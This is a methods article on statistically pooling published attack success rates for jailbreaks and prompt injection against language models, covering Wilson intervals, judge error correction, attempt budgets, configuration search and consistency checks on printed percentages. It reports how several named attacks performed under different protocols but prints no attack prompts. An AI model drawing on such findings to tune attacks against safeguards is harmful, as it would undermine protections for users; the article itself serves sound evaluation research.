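# Pooling published attack success rates: Wilson score intervals and the limits of the independent Bernoulli assumption

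## Attack success rates, Bernoulli trials and confidence intervals

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trials in which an attack made an AI system do something it should have refused to do. Researchers who study the security of language models report it as a percentage, so 46 successes in 200 trials make an ASR of 23%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) observes that people now routinely use these rates to claim that one model is more vulnerable than another, that a new safeguard worked, or that one attack works better than others.

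Many papers test similar attacks on similar models, so a reader may want to pool their success rates into one figure. A pooled figure needs a margin of uncertainty, which can be calculated with the Wilson score interval, published by the American statistician Edwin B. Wilson in 1927. The calculation uses only the number of successes and the number of trials. It assumes that the trials are independent and share one probability of success, but trials of attacks on language models often break that assumption.

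### One trial, from prompt to rate

A benchmark is a set of test tasks together with a way of scoring them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon, such as mathematical reasoning. Each task or request in a benchmark is a prompt. Suppose a researcher has a benchmark of 200 harmful requests, and number 17 asks for a letter that falsely accuses a neighbour of theft.

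The researcher applies attack A, which turns prompt 17 into a new input for the model. A judge compares the model's response with the original request and labels it 1 if it meets the criteria for success and 0 if it does not. The judge may be a person, a simple rule or another language model. For prompt 17, the label is 1.

That label completes one trial, which is a single outcome scored as success or failure. The trial adds one to the denominator of the attack success rate and, because this attack succeeded, one to the numerator. The other 199 prompts yield 45 more successes, so the paper reports 46 out of 200, or 23%.

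An ASR is always a rate of successes according to some judge, and the choice of judge can change it greatly. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three models with 50 requests each. (A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.) One attack, labelled "low-resource languages", scored 144 successes out of 150 when the judge was a rule that counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, but only 4 out of 150 when the judge was a language model that also rated how specific and convincing the answer was.

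The denominator needs the same care. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt once and comply with it the next time. A run is one repetition of the same prompt under the same settings, usually with a new random seed (the number that starts off the random choices). Suppose the researcher runs prompt 17 five times and the labels come out 1, 0, 0, 1, 0. One paper might count five trials with two successes, while another might give the attacker an attempt budget of five and count a single successful trial, because at least one attempt worked. Under the common definition that Nguyen and colleagues set out, a request counts as a success if any of its allowed responses succeeds, so the rate is a fraction of requests, not responses. Chouldechova and colleagues think the name "attack success rate" is misleading for this reason, since it suggests a fraction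 of attacks.

### Bernoulli trials and the binomial distribution

The simplest model of a trial is the Bernoulli trial, a random experiment that succeeds with probability $p$ and fails with probability $1-p$. If $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, then $Y$ has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$. The variance is largest at $p=0.5$, where the outcome is hardest to guess, and is zero when success is impossible or certain.

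The ASR is an estimate of $p$, which can't be observed directly, so a report has to specify what $p$ is the probability of. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) treats $p$ as the probability that the attack succeeds on a new prompt from the same distribution as the prompts in the dataset. Under this interpretation, the 200 requests in the invented benchmark are a sample, and the researcher wants to estimate how often the attack would succeed across all the requests that could have been included.

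Now take $n$ Bernoulli trials with the same $p$, none of which affects or resembles any other beyond sharing that $p$. The number of successes $X$ follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(X=x)=\binom{n}{x}p^x(1-p)^{n-x}.$$

The factor $p^x(1-p)^{n-x}$ is the probability of one particular sequence with $x$ successes, and the binomial coefficient counts all such sequences. Multiplying the probabilities of separate trials is valid only if the trials are independent.

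The mean of $X$ is $np$ and its variance is $np(1-p)$. The variance formula relies on independence too, because the variances of independent quantities add, and each of the $n$ trials contributes $p(1-p)$. If the trials tended to succeed or fail together, the sum would also include positive covariances and the variance would be larger.

Dividing by $n$ turns the count into a rate, $\hat p = X/n$, with mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)/n$. The square root of that variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one:

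$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat p)=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Because $n$ sits under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many trials. Beyer and colleagues give the example of 75 successes on 150 prompts, where the estimate is 50%, the standard error is 4.08 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. They report that datasets of harmful prompts commonly hold between 100 and 500 prompts, and that some evaluations use as few as 40. Even with 500 prompts, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of more than four points. Many published differences between attacks are no bigger than that and would need a closer look before anyone believed them. Beyer and colleagues also warn that the real uncertainty is probably larger, because the randomness of the responses and shifts in the kind of prompt add noise.

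### Confidence intervals and coverage

A confidence interval is a range that a fixed procedure computes from the data. The "95%" describes the procedure, meaning that if the study were repeated many times, 95% of the ranges should contain the true value. Coverage is the percentage that actually do, which can differ from 95%.

Suppose an attack's true success probability is 20% and a researcher tries it on ten independent prompts. The researcher then computes the textbook (Wald) interval, which is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 times its estimated standard error. The binomial formula gives the probability of each possible number of successes.

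| Successes out of 10 | Probability | 95% Wald interval | Contains 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 0% to 0% | no |
| 1 | 26.8% | −8.6% to 28.6% | yes |
| 2 | 30.2% | −4.8% to 44.8% | yes |
| 3 | 20.1% | 1.6% to 58.4% | yes |
| 4 | 8.8% | 9.6% to 70.4% | yes |
| 5 | 2.6% | 19.0% to 81.0% | yes |
| 6 or more | 0.6% | starts at 29.6% or higher | no |

Adding up the probabilities in the rows marked "yes" gives a coverage of 88.6%, not 95%. Most of the shortfall comes from the first row. With no successes the estimated standard error is zero, and the interval collapses to a single point that is wrong. (The negative limits are another defect of this formula, and the Wilson interval has neither.)

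These coverage failures occurred with perfectly independent trials. Coverage can fail because the formula is a poor approximation, as it was here, or because the data violate the formula's assumptions, and a better formula fixes only the first problem.

The meaning of an interval also depends on what is being repeated. *Membrane* (2026), a paper on a defence for AI agents, reports Wilson intervals computed from a single pass over 320 harmful prompts. These intervals describe the variation from sampling prompts, and do not predict the result of a rerun on the same prompts. The paper reports the variation between three random seeds separately, because running the same items with a new seed does not add independent draws.

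### Why a meta-analysis usually has only summaries

*Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* defines meta-analysis roughly as searching systematically for the quantitative evidence on a question and combining it by statistical methods. *Random effects meta‐analysis* adds that the results come from several *independent* studies, and this independence will matter later.

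The ideal raw data for attack success rates would be a table with one row per trial, giving the prompt, the run, the model, the attack and the judge's label. Such a table would show whether the successes were spread over the benchmark or concentrated on a few easy prompts. Every evaluation generates this information, but according to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), evaluators routinely discard it once they have computed the overall score. The paper's own archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 test items, so releasing such data is feasible.

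Papers report attack success rates as tables of percentages. Each entry in the main table of Nguyen and colleagues covers 50 requests, so a reader can convert 0.92 back into 46 successes but cannot tell which requests succeeded. Some benchmarks offer a finer breakdown. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) gives unsafe-response rates by type of hazard, ranging from 14.78% to 22.66% under attack, but each rate is still an average over many prompts. It also leaves one category of attack out of its results because of a limitation in the judge.

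Published results often omit even the sample size. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gathered more than 200,000 published AI evaluation results in 31 formats. With each format given equal weight, 30% of entries recorded the number of samples and 23% recorded the temperature, the setting that controls how random the responses are. These figures cover all kinds of AI evaluation, and papers on attacks may do better or worse. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers published between 2018 and 2024 and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Anyone who pools published attack success rates therefore mostly has to calculate the intervals themselves.

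There is usually no second source to consult either. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 49,865 model-benchmark pairs and found that 98.2% had results from only one party and nearly all lacked the inputs needed for a rerun. Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak papers often define the ASR ambiguously and omit its computation from their released code. They ran their own experiments because reanalyzing logged data was not enough for their case study.

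### What a reader wants from a pooled rate

People who ask for "the" success rate of an attack may want its average over past studies, or a forecast of the rate a laboratory should expect in a new test on a comparable model. They may also want a comparison, such as whether attack A succeeds more often than attack B, or whether an attack succeeds less often once a defence is in place.

Suppose three papers each try an attack on 100 prompts and report success rates of 20%, 25% and 75%. The average is 40%. Treating the results as a single sample of 300 trials gives a 95% interval of about 34% to 46%, which contains none of the three reported rates. This interval may be adequate for describing the average, but it is useless for predicting the result of a fourth paper, which could plausibly be near 20% or 75%. Differences between the papers, such as the model, the judge or the attempt budget,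 evidently affect the success rate more than sampling variation does.

Statisticians in medicine have argued for years that a meta-analysis should report more than the mean. For meta-analyses in which each study has its own true value, *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* calls the mean an incomplete summary and regards predictions for a new study as potentially the most relevant result. That seems right for security as well, since a company deciding whether to release a model has to consider how well the next attack might work, not just the average of past attacks.

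If attack A averages 60% over one group of papers and attack B averages 40% over another, the gap may reflect weaker target models or a more lenient judge in the first group. Papers that test both attacks on the same prompts provide better evidence, but the precision of the comparison depends on how often A succeeded on a prompt where B failed, which readers can't work out from the two percentages alone.

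All three uses need a sound margin of uncertainty, which is hard to get from a published summary. The interval formula uses only the numbers of successes and trials, not how the trials were related. Suppose a paper reports 50% with $n=150$. The trials may be 150 prompts run once each or 50 prompts run three times each, and the formula gives the same interval for both. But if the three runs of a prompt always ended alike, the 150 trials would hold no more information than 50, and the standard error would be 7.1 points instead of 4.1. The effect was less extreme in *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate software tools. It pooled about 252 trials per model and condition, in which sets of three runs shared the same model and scenario text, and its significance test did not account for the resulting correlation. When the researchers kept one randomly chosen run from each set,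 about 84 trials remained, and 13 of the 16 significant differences were still significant. This check requires the outcome of each run, so a reader who has only the percentage and the sample size cannot do it.

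## Which published rates measure the same thing

Averaging two success rates makes sense only if both estimate the same kind of quantity. A medical reviewer would not average a two-year survival rate with a three-year one, because the result is not a survival rate over any period. Chouldechova and colleagues use this analogy to criticise comparisons between papers on attacks, where rates whose definitions differ just as much are all called ASR. Their argument is about comparing rates, but it also applies to averaging them.

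### Conceptual coherence and measurement validity

Suppose attack T scores 65% and attack C scores 40% against the same model. T scored higher in these tests, but calling it the better attack makes a claim about requests that nobody tested. That claim compares the attacks' underlying success probabilities, so each published rate has to serve as an estimate of one.

That probability depends on what counts as success, which population of harmful requests matters, what access and resources the attacker has, and what rule combines the outcomes of single attempts into one outcome per request.

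Chouldechova and colleagues derive two requirements from this. *Conceptual coherence* means that the two probabilities are worth comparing, given the claim being made. *Measurement validity* means that each published rate is a sound measurement of its own probability, so the benchmark's prompts must represent the intended population and the judge must apply the intended criterion. A larger sample narrows the interval around whatever the study measured, but it doesn't help meet either requirement.

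### Attempt budgets and sampling settings

Huang and colleagues (2023) reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for an older one, GCG, against the same Llama 2 model. For GCG they generated one response per prompt. For their own attack they generated 392 responses per prompt, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. A prompt with a 1% chance of success on each independent try has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 tries. The two rates therefore measure different things, and the gap between them can't show which attack is better.

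Chouldechova and colleagues reran part of this experiment with 100 prompts, taking 49 responses per prompt under each of 49 sampling settings. The success rate of a single response stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to succeed on any one try, but more prompts went from almost no chance to a small chance, which is enough to make at least one success in 49 tries likely. Temperature may therefore have little effect on the rate a paper reports if it allows one try, but a large effect if it allows fifty.

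With extra tries, unmodified prompts can succeed almost as often as an attack. Chu and colleagues (2024) reported 88% for the best attack they tried on Llama 2 7B, with about 50 tries per prompt, and 31% for the unmodified prompts with one try. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unmodified prompts 50 tries at a high temperature, the rate was 83%. They used a different judge, so 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable either, but the single-try baseline clearly exaggerated the attack's advantage.

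Nguyen and colleagues showed that the arrangement of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On the model Vicuna-7B, "rewriting" scored 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while "DeepInception" scored 32% with a single response. When the researchers allowed both attacks at most five candidate responses per request, rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. The new protocol also gave rewriting fewer starting points, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. They ran each version once, on 50 requests, but a fall from 64% to 16% is too large to be sampling error alone.

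Averaging the two results for rewriting gives 40%, which isn't the success rate under either protocol. Converting a rate from one budget to another requires knowing how the chance of success varies between prompts, which can't be determined from the published percentage alone.

### Prompt sets and target models

Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts that were meant to violate the usage policies of AI companies. Without any attack, success rates ranged from 31% to 52% across models and reached 80% to 94% in some categories. Rates this high mean that either the models were very unsafe or many of the prompts were harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts, which included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that complying with one of the ten prompts on political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, that seven were borderline, and that two were clearly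 permitted. A success rate on such prompts partly measures how often a model answers ordinary questions.

Prompt sets can also be filtered on purpose. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* started from about 12,000 prompts and kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two of 12 models. It ranked these by how many models responded safely, and two reviewers picked 24 prompts for each type of hazard from the top 75. Models usually refuse the selected prompts but sometimes don't, so the prompts suit measuring how much an attack weakens a model. The resulting rate does not estimate how often the attack would work on unfiltered requests.

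Differences between target models are real differences in vulnerability and don't change what the rate measures. Under one of the judges that Nguyen and colleagues used, an attack labelled "PAP" succeeded on 22% of requests against Llama 2, 36% against Qwen3-8B and 100% against Vicuna. The average, about 53%, is a valid summary of how the attack did over these three models, but its usefulness depends on which models are included. Llama 2 and Vicuna date from 2023, and a pooled rate mostly from models of that age is weak evidence about current ones. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* reports that some published success rates could not be reproduced, and suggests as one reason that the original papers tested more susceptible models.

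### The best of many configurations

Most attacks have settings of their own, and a paper may print only the rate for the setting that worked best. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two measures to print beside it. The *Variant Sensitivity Measure* (VSM) is the relative gap between the best configuration and the average one:

$$\mathrm{VSM}=\frac{\text{best ASR}-\text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}.$$

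It is 0 when all configurations do equally well and approaches 1 when only one of many works. *Union Coverage* is the share of prompts on which at least one configuration succeeded.

Researchers tested nine configurations of the PAIR attack and 36 of the bijection learning attack on 100 prompts, using one judge.

| Attack and target model | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
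| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

For PAIR, the last column covers only the three configurations with the most rounds. On Mistral-7B, the best configuration of bijection learning succeeded five times as often as the average one, but it failed on 19 prompts where at least one other configuration succeeded.

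The VSM depends on which configurations the researchers included. Bijection learning has a grid of 36 configurations, most of which rarely succeed on Mistral-7B. Keeping only the six in the most successful row raises the mean to 65.7% and lowers the VSM from 0.80 to 0.19. Union Coverage allows the attacker one try per configuration, so a pooled analysis should group the 100% in the table with other rates that allow 36 tries per prompt.

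Maple and colleagues accept that the best rate correctly describes the strongest single configuration, but argue that it can't show whether the attack works reliably or only after a long search. It also leaves out the prompts on which only other configurations succeed. They raise these limits in response to what they call the strongest counterargument, that the best rate is the right one to report because a real attacker would use the best configuration.

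Pooling also has a statistical problem, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. If nine configurations all have a true rate of 50% and a researcher tests each on 100 independent prompts, the best of the nine will score about 57% on average. Using the same prompts for all nine reduces this bias but may not remove it. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* avoids most of it because it used about 15 development prompts to choose the most successful configurations, then left those prompts out of its results. Its rates still describe tuned attacks, so they don't belong in an average with rates for untuned ones.

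### Different criteria and imperfect judges

Judges differ in their criteria for success as well as in their error rates. According to the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, "success" in published work may mean that the model did not explicitly refuse, that it made a real attempt to answer, or that its response fulfilled the harmful purpose of the request.

Nguyen and colleagues measured the success rate of the "low-resource languages" attack at 96.0% with keyword matching (which looks only for refusal phrases), 62.7% with a trained classifier, and 2.7% with a language model using a scoring rubric. The attack ranked first of the eight under keyword matching and the classifier, and last under the rubric. They found that 31 of Vicuna's 50 final responses only restated the request in English, which neither refuses the request nor helps with it. DeepInception scored 0% with the classifier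 and 37.3% with the rubric, so the rubric was not always the strictest judge. Without independent human labels for the responses, we can't tell from the disagreement which judge was wrong.

Once two papers share a criterion, the effect of judge error follows a simple formula. *Sensitivity* is the probability that a judge labels a true success as a success, and is also called recall. *Specificity* is the probability that it labels a true failure as a failure. If the true rate is $\theta$, a judge with sensitivity $Se$ and specificity $Sp$ will on average report

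$$p_{\text{obs}} = Se\,\theta + (1-Sp)(1-\theta).$$

The first term contains the real successes that the judge catches, and the second contains its false alarms.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automated judges with the majority vote of three human annotators on 596 responses. One judge was a classifier trained for the task, and the other three were small general-purpose language models given a short instruction. Gao published each judge's precision (the share of its "success" labels that are correct), recall and accuracy. These figures imply that the humans labelled 270 responses (45.3%) as harmful, and they can also be used to calculate the attack success rate each judge would have reported.

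| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported rate (true rate 45.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.974 | 0.84 | 52.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.648 | 0.87 | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.174 | 0.99 | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.059 | 0.99 | 3.0% |

For the classifier, the formula gives $0.974\times0.453+0.16\times0.547\approx0.529$. All four judges scored the same responses, so the spread from 3% to 53% comes entirely from the judges. Gao did not tune the instructions and tested no large commercial model, so the worst figures may not apply well to the judges in better-funded papers. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports a better result for GPT-4 on 100 human-labelled responses. GPT-4 and a keyword rule each missed 13.2% of the harmful responses, but GPT-4 wrongly flagged only 4.8% of the harmless ones, compared with 53.2% for the keyword rule.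 Those figures imply a true rate of 38%, which GPT-4 would report as 36% and the keyword rule as 66%.

### Correcting for judge error

Solving the formula for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out for automated judges:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p_{\text{obs}}+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}.$$

The denominator must not be zero, since a judge with $Se+Sp=1$ flags successes and failures equally often and its labels carry no information. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) assumes that the judge does better than random guessing, which makes the denominator positive. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. By Gao's figures, the denominator for the HarmBench classifier is 0.81, so one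 extra percentage point in the reported rate adds 1.2 points to the corrected rate. For Qwen2.5-3B the denominator is 0.053, and one extra point adds about 19.

Sensitivity and specificity are estimated from a limited number of human labels, so *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval for the corrected rate. A plain Wilson interval around the judge's uncorrected rate ignores the uncertainty in these estimates and is centred on the wrong value.

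The formula isn't useful for a reported rate of 0%, because it returns zero or a negative number. *Catching One in Five* (2026) concludes that a reader given a judge's 0% rate can't bound the true rate without independent human labels. It also points out that the error rates must refer to the same unit as the reported rate. Error rates for single responses can't correct a share of prompts with several tries each, because the judge can err on each additional response.

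Gao recommends a simpler correction, multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. For the classifier this gives 44.1%, close to the true 45.3%. But the product leaves out successes the judge missed, and Gao acknowledges that missed successes are the main problem with the other three judges. Precision also depends on how common success is. If only 5% of responses were harmful, the same classifier would report about 20%, and multiplying by the original precision of 0.835 would give 17%. Someone pooling papers should extract sensitivity and specificity instead.

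Even these are safe to carry over to another paper only if the judge errs equally often on the new responses. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each have a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. On the first system, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.84, which gives a measured rate of 46%. On the second, the values are 0.90 and 0.70, which gives 60%.

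The same judge can be more accurate in some conditions, or on some target models, than on others. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of AI agents with and without stored memories, checked one judge against human labels on 855 responses in each condition. The judge's specificity was 0.95 without memory and 0.83 with it. Unsafe responses rose from 9.7% to 20.7% according to the human labels, and from 13.3% to 33.6% according to the judge, an increase nearly twice as large. In *MultiBreak* (2026), one judge's agreement with human annotators ranged from 77% to 93% depending on the target model.

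Judge error can be harmless to a comparison, but this has to be checked. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) compared a judge with one human annotator on 250 responses from four experimental conditions. Switching to human labels would have changed the success rates by between −3.4 and +7.2 points without reversing any of the main orderings.

Few papers report enough data to correct the rate in each condition. *ScopeBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents stay within the limits of a task, reports the uncorrected rate as its main result and the corrected rate, bounded between 0 and 1, as a sensitivity analysis. This approach also suits a pooled estimate, because a correction based on borrowed error rates may add more error than it removes.

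### What a standardised benchmark holds fixed

The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* tries to fix most of these choices in advance. It submits the same 264 prompts to eight models, with and without an attack, in single exchanges. It keeps the judge's configuration constant throughout and the sampling settings constant within each comparison. A written standard defines a violation by two scores, one for whether the response treats harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for whether it gives real help with that behaviour. Averaged over everything tested, the rate of unsafe responses was 11.08% without an attack and 18.65% with one, a gap of 7.57 points.

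This consistency required a narrow scope. The benchmark doesn't cover multi-turn attacks, images, agents with tools or closed models. The organisers dropped specialised advice as a hazard because a response needs only a disclaimer to meet the standard, and an attacker would ignore the disclaimer. They lost two of ten selected models when the hosting service changed its offerings. They withhold the attack prompts to limit misuse and keep developers from tuning models to the test. They also withhold each model's results by hazard, because they can't yet calculate margins of error that account for the judge's mistakes. Outsiders therefore can't regroup the data to match another study. The gap fell from 19.8 points in the previous version to 7.57, but the organisers warn against reading this as an improvement in safety, because the models, prompts, attacks and judge all changed.

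Standardisation did not cure judge error. On 859 human-labelled responses, the judge missed 16.4% of violations and flagged 37.9% of the acceptable responses. Putting these figures and the 18.65% into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives

$$\hat\theta=\frac{0.1865-0.379}{0.836+0.621-1}\approx-0.42.$$

A rate of minus 42% is impossible. On average, a judge that does better than guessing can't report a success rate below its own false-alarm rate, so its false-alarm rate on the benchmark's actual responses must have been at most about 19%, not 37.9%. The measured error rates evidently don't carry over from the labelled set to the main results even within a single project, so there is no reason to expect error rates borrowed from a different paper to carry over any better.

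### Why a random-effects model does not settle the matter

Random-effects meta-analysis is designed for studies that differ. It assumes that each paper has its own true rate, drawn from a distribution, and estimates the mean and spread of that distribution. One could therefore argue that differences between papers widen the interval around the pooled rate but don't invalidate it.

Treating published attack success rates as a distribution works when the papers measure the same thing in different circumstances. If ten papers use the same success criterion and attack budget on ten models, the distribution describes how vulnerability varies between models, and its mean and spread are both meaningful.

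Pooling fails where the definitions differ. If three papers had each published a different one of Nguyen and colleagues' rates for low-resource languages (96.0%, 62.7% and 2.7%), the equally weighted mean would be 53.8%. A fourth paper that also used keyword matching and found 96.0% would raise the mean to 64.4%, although nothing about the attack or the language models had changed. The mean therefore depends on how many papers use each judge. The pooling model would correctly report a very large spread, but that spread would reflect researchers' choices of judge, and a forecast for the next paper would depend mostly on which judge it used.

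### A coding sheet and a rule for pooling

The sheet below lists what to extract from each paper before looking at its success rates. It draws on the records that Nguyen and colleagues recommend for reproducing an evaluation. The entry on missing labels comes from *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), which excludes responses without a judge's label from the rate. Another paper might count them as failures and report a lower rate from the same data.

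| Item | What to record | If papers differ, or the item is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Success criterion | No refusal, an attempt to answer, or a fulfilled request; any score threshold | Separate pools; leave out if unknown |
| Unit | Share of responses or share of prompts | Separate pools; leave out if unknown |
| Attempt budget | Tries per prompt, stopping rule, how the final response was picked | Separate pools; leave out if unknown |
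| Attacker's access | Prompts only, sampling settings, or the model's internals | Separate pools |
| Configuration | How many the authors tried, which one they printed, on which prompts they chose it | Separate best rates from typical ones; flag if unknown |
| Judge | Name, version, instructions; sensitivity and specificity, and on which responses | Stratify by judge; flag if nobody validated it |
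| Missing labels | Number, and whether they count as failures | Recompute both ways if the counts allow |
| Prompt set | Name, version, size, any filtering | Stratify |
| Target model | Exact version, host, test date | Stratify by model or generation |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, system prompt, length limit | Stratify if the budget exceeds one try |
| Baseline | Rate for unmodified prompts with the same budget | Without it, make no claim about what the attack adds |

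Two rates for the same attack can be pooled if they share the same success criterion, unit, attempt budget and attacker access, and if both describe a best configuration or both describe a typical one. If they match on these but differ in judge, prompt set, target model or sampling settings, the analyst should first estimate a separate rate for each group. An overall average is defensible only if the groups are similar or the reader wants an average over that mix. A rate should be left out if an unreported detail could shift it by more than the differences under study. An unknown attempt budget is nearly always reason to exclude a rate, since a change of protocol moved one attack's rate from 64% to 16%.

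Comparisons of two attacks within one paper are less affected by these differences, because a lenient judge or easy prompts usually distort both rates, and part of the distortion cancels. It doesn't cancel if the judge errs more often on one attack's responses, or if the two attacks had different budgets, as in the comparison by Huang and colleagues.

Anyone pooling success rates should write down the rule for including papers before extracting any rates, and should list every excluded paper with the reason. Almost any two papers differ in some way, so someone who has already seen the percentages can find grounds to drop the inconvenient ones.

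## Recovering successes and trials from a printed percentage

The formulas for intervals and for pooling require two whole numbers from each paper, the successes $x$ and the trials $n$. Papers on attacks usually print a percentage instead, and few add any other statistics. In *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 40 papers that use attack success rates and found statistical tests in four. Two of the four used their tests for other purposes (agreement between annotators and leaks of private data), so the strict figure is two papers, or 5%. Those two reported precision and recall, which don't measure sampling error either. Two out of 40 is a small count, so the Wilson interval is wide (1.4% to 16.5%), but Bean and colleagues found a similarly low share among benchmark papers in general.

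### Rounding and the range of counts

If a paper prints a rate of $P$ percent for $n$ trials, the best guess at the count is

$$x=\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{nP}{100}\right).$$

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) studies a defence against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in documents or web pages that an AI agent reads. The paper applies this formula to its own results to recover the count behind each percentage. For example, a rate of 95.7% on 208 samples gives 0.957 × 208 ≈ 199.06, so the count is 199. The paper then uses each count to calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact interval derived directly from the binomial distribution.

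Several counts can round to the same percentage. If $\delta$ is half a unit in the last printed digit, the compatible counts are the whole numbers in the range

$$\frac{n(P-\delta)}{100}\;\le\; x\;\le\;\frac{n(P+\delta)}{100}.$$

The range contains about $2\delta n/100$ possible success counts, so a percentage printed to one decimal place determines the count for up to about 1,000 trials, and one printed to two decimal places does so for up to about 10,000.

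One benchmark in *Meta-SecAlign* is well beyond that limit. The printed rate is 0.2% of 31,134 samples, which fits any count from 47 to 77. Chen and colleagues used 62 and got an interval of 0.15% to 0.26%. The intervals for 47 and 77 together span about 0.11% to 0.31%, which is nearly twice as wide. When a printed rate fits more than one count, the analyst should calculate intervals for the lowest and highest counts and use the outer limits.

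### The GRIM test

Sometimes the range holds no whole number, so no count out of $n$ gives the printed figure. *The GRIM Test* (Brown and Heathers, 2017) introduced a check for this and applied it to averages in psychology papers. GRIM stands for Granularity-Related Inconsistency of Means. The average of 20 whole numbers, for example, must be a multiple of 0.05, so it can't be 3.47. An attack success rate is an average of $n$ zeros and ones, so before rounding it must be a multiple of $100/n$ percent.

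The test is most powerful for small samples. With 144 trials, only 145 of the 10,001 percentages with two decimal places are possible, so a figure unrelated to 144 would fail about 98.6% of the time. With more than 10,000 trials, every figure passes. An R function described in *grim-stats* calculates the probability that an unrelated figure fails and has a setting for percentages.

A failed test means that either the reported figures or the assumptions behind the test are wrong. Fazekas and Kovács (2023) draw the same conclusion from failures of the similar tests they developed for machine learning in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*. One such assumption is the rounding rule. Machado and colleagues tested attacks on 520 prompts, and six of the 12 rates in their first table of results match no count out of 520 under ordinary rounding.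 All 12 match if the extra digits were cut off. For example, 8 out of 520 is 1.538%, which the table gives as 1.53%. Fazekas and Kovács double $\delta$ to allow for cut-off digits, and anyone checking attack success rates should do the same before drawing conclusions.

Their tests can also check several scores at once by searching for counts that fit all of them. This is useful for a judge's validation figures, where a paper may print accuracy and sensitivity but not the underlying counts. The software package *mlscorecheck* (2023) automates the search. An earlier version of the method was applied to more than 100 papers on finding blood vessels in retinal images. It showed that most of the papers ranked algorithms by figures that weren't directly comparable, even though the papers used the same test images.

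### A rate of 1.16% from 144 trials

*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) compares prompt injection attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark that pairs ordinary user tasks with injected ones. Its appendix prints a Wilson interval beside every rate. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it gives $n=144$, the number of pairs in the banking part of the benchmark. One rate is 1.16%, with an interval of 0.38% to 4.92%.

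One success in 144 trials is 0.69% and two are 1.39%, so no whole number of successes gives the printed 1.16%. The printed interval, however, is the Wilson interval for 2/144. All the other nonzero rates in the column have the same problem.

| Attack | Printed rate | Printed interval | Count out of 144 that gives the interval | Count out of 949 that gives the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.16% | 0.38% to 4.92% | 2 (1.39%) | 11 |
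| System Message | 1.05% | 0.38% to 4.92% | 2 (1.39%) | 10 |
| Important Instructions | 3.37% | 1.49% to 7.87% | 5 (3.47%) | 32 |
| Tool Knowledge | 5.69% | 2.84% to 10.58% | 8 (5.56%) | 54 |
| AutoInject | 12.59% | 8.06% to 18.89% | 18 (12.50%) | none |

The intervals match counts obtained by multiplying each rate by 144 and rounding to a whole number. But the first four rates fit counts out of 949, the size of the full benchmark, which the researchers used for three other models. An unrelated rate would fit a count out of 949 about one time in ten, so four matches are unlikely to be chance. Perhaps those four attacks ran on the full benchmark and only AutoInject, the researchers' own attack, ran on the banking part.

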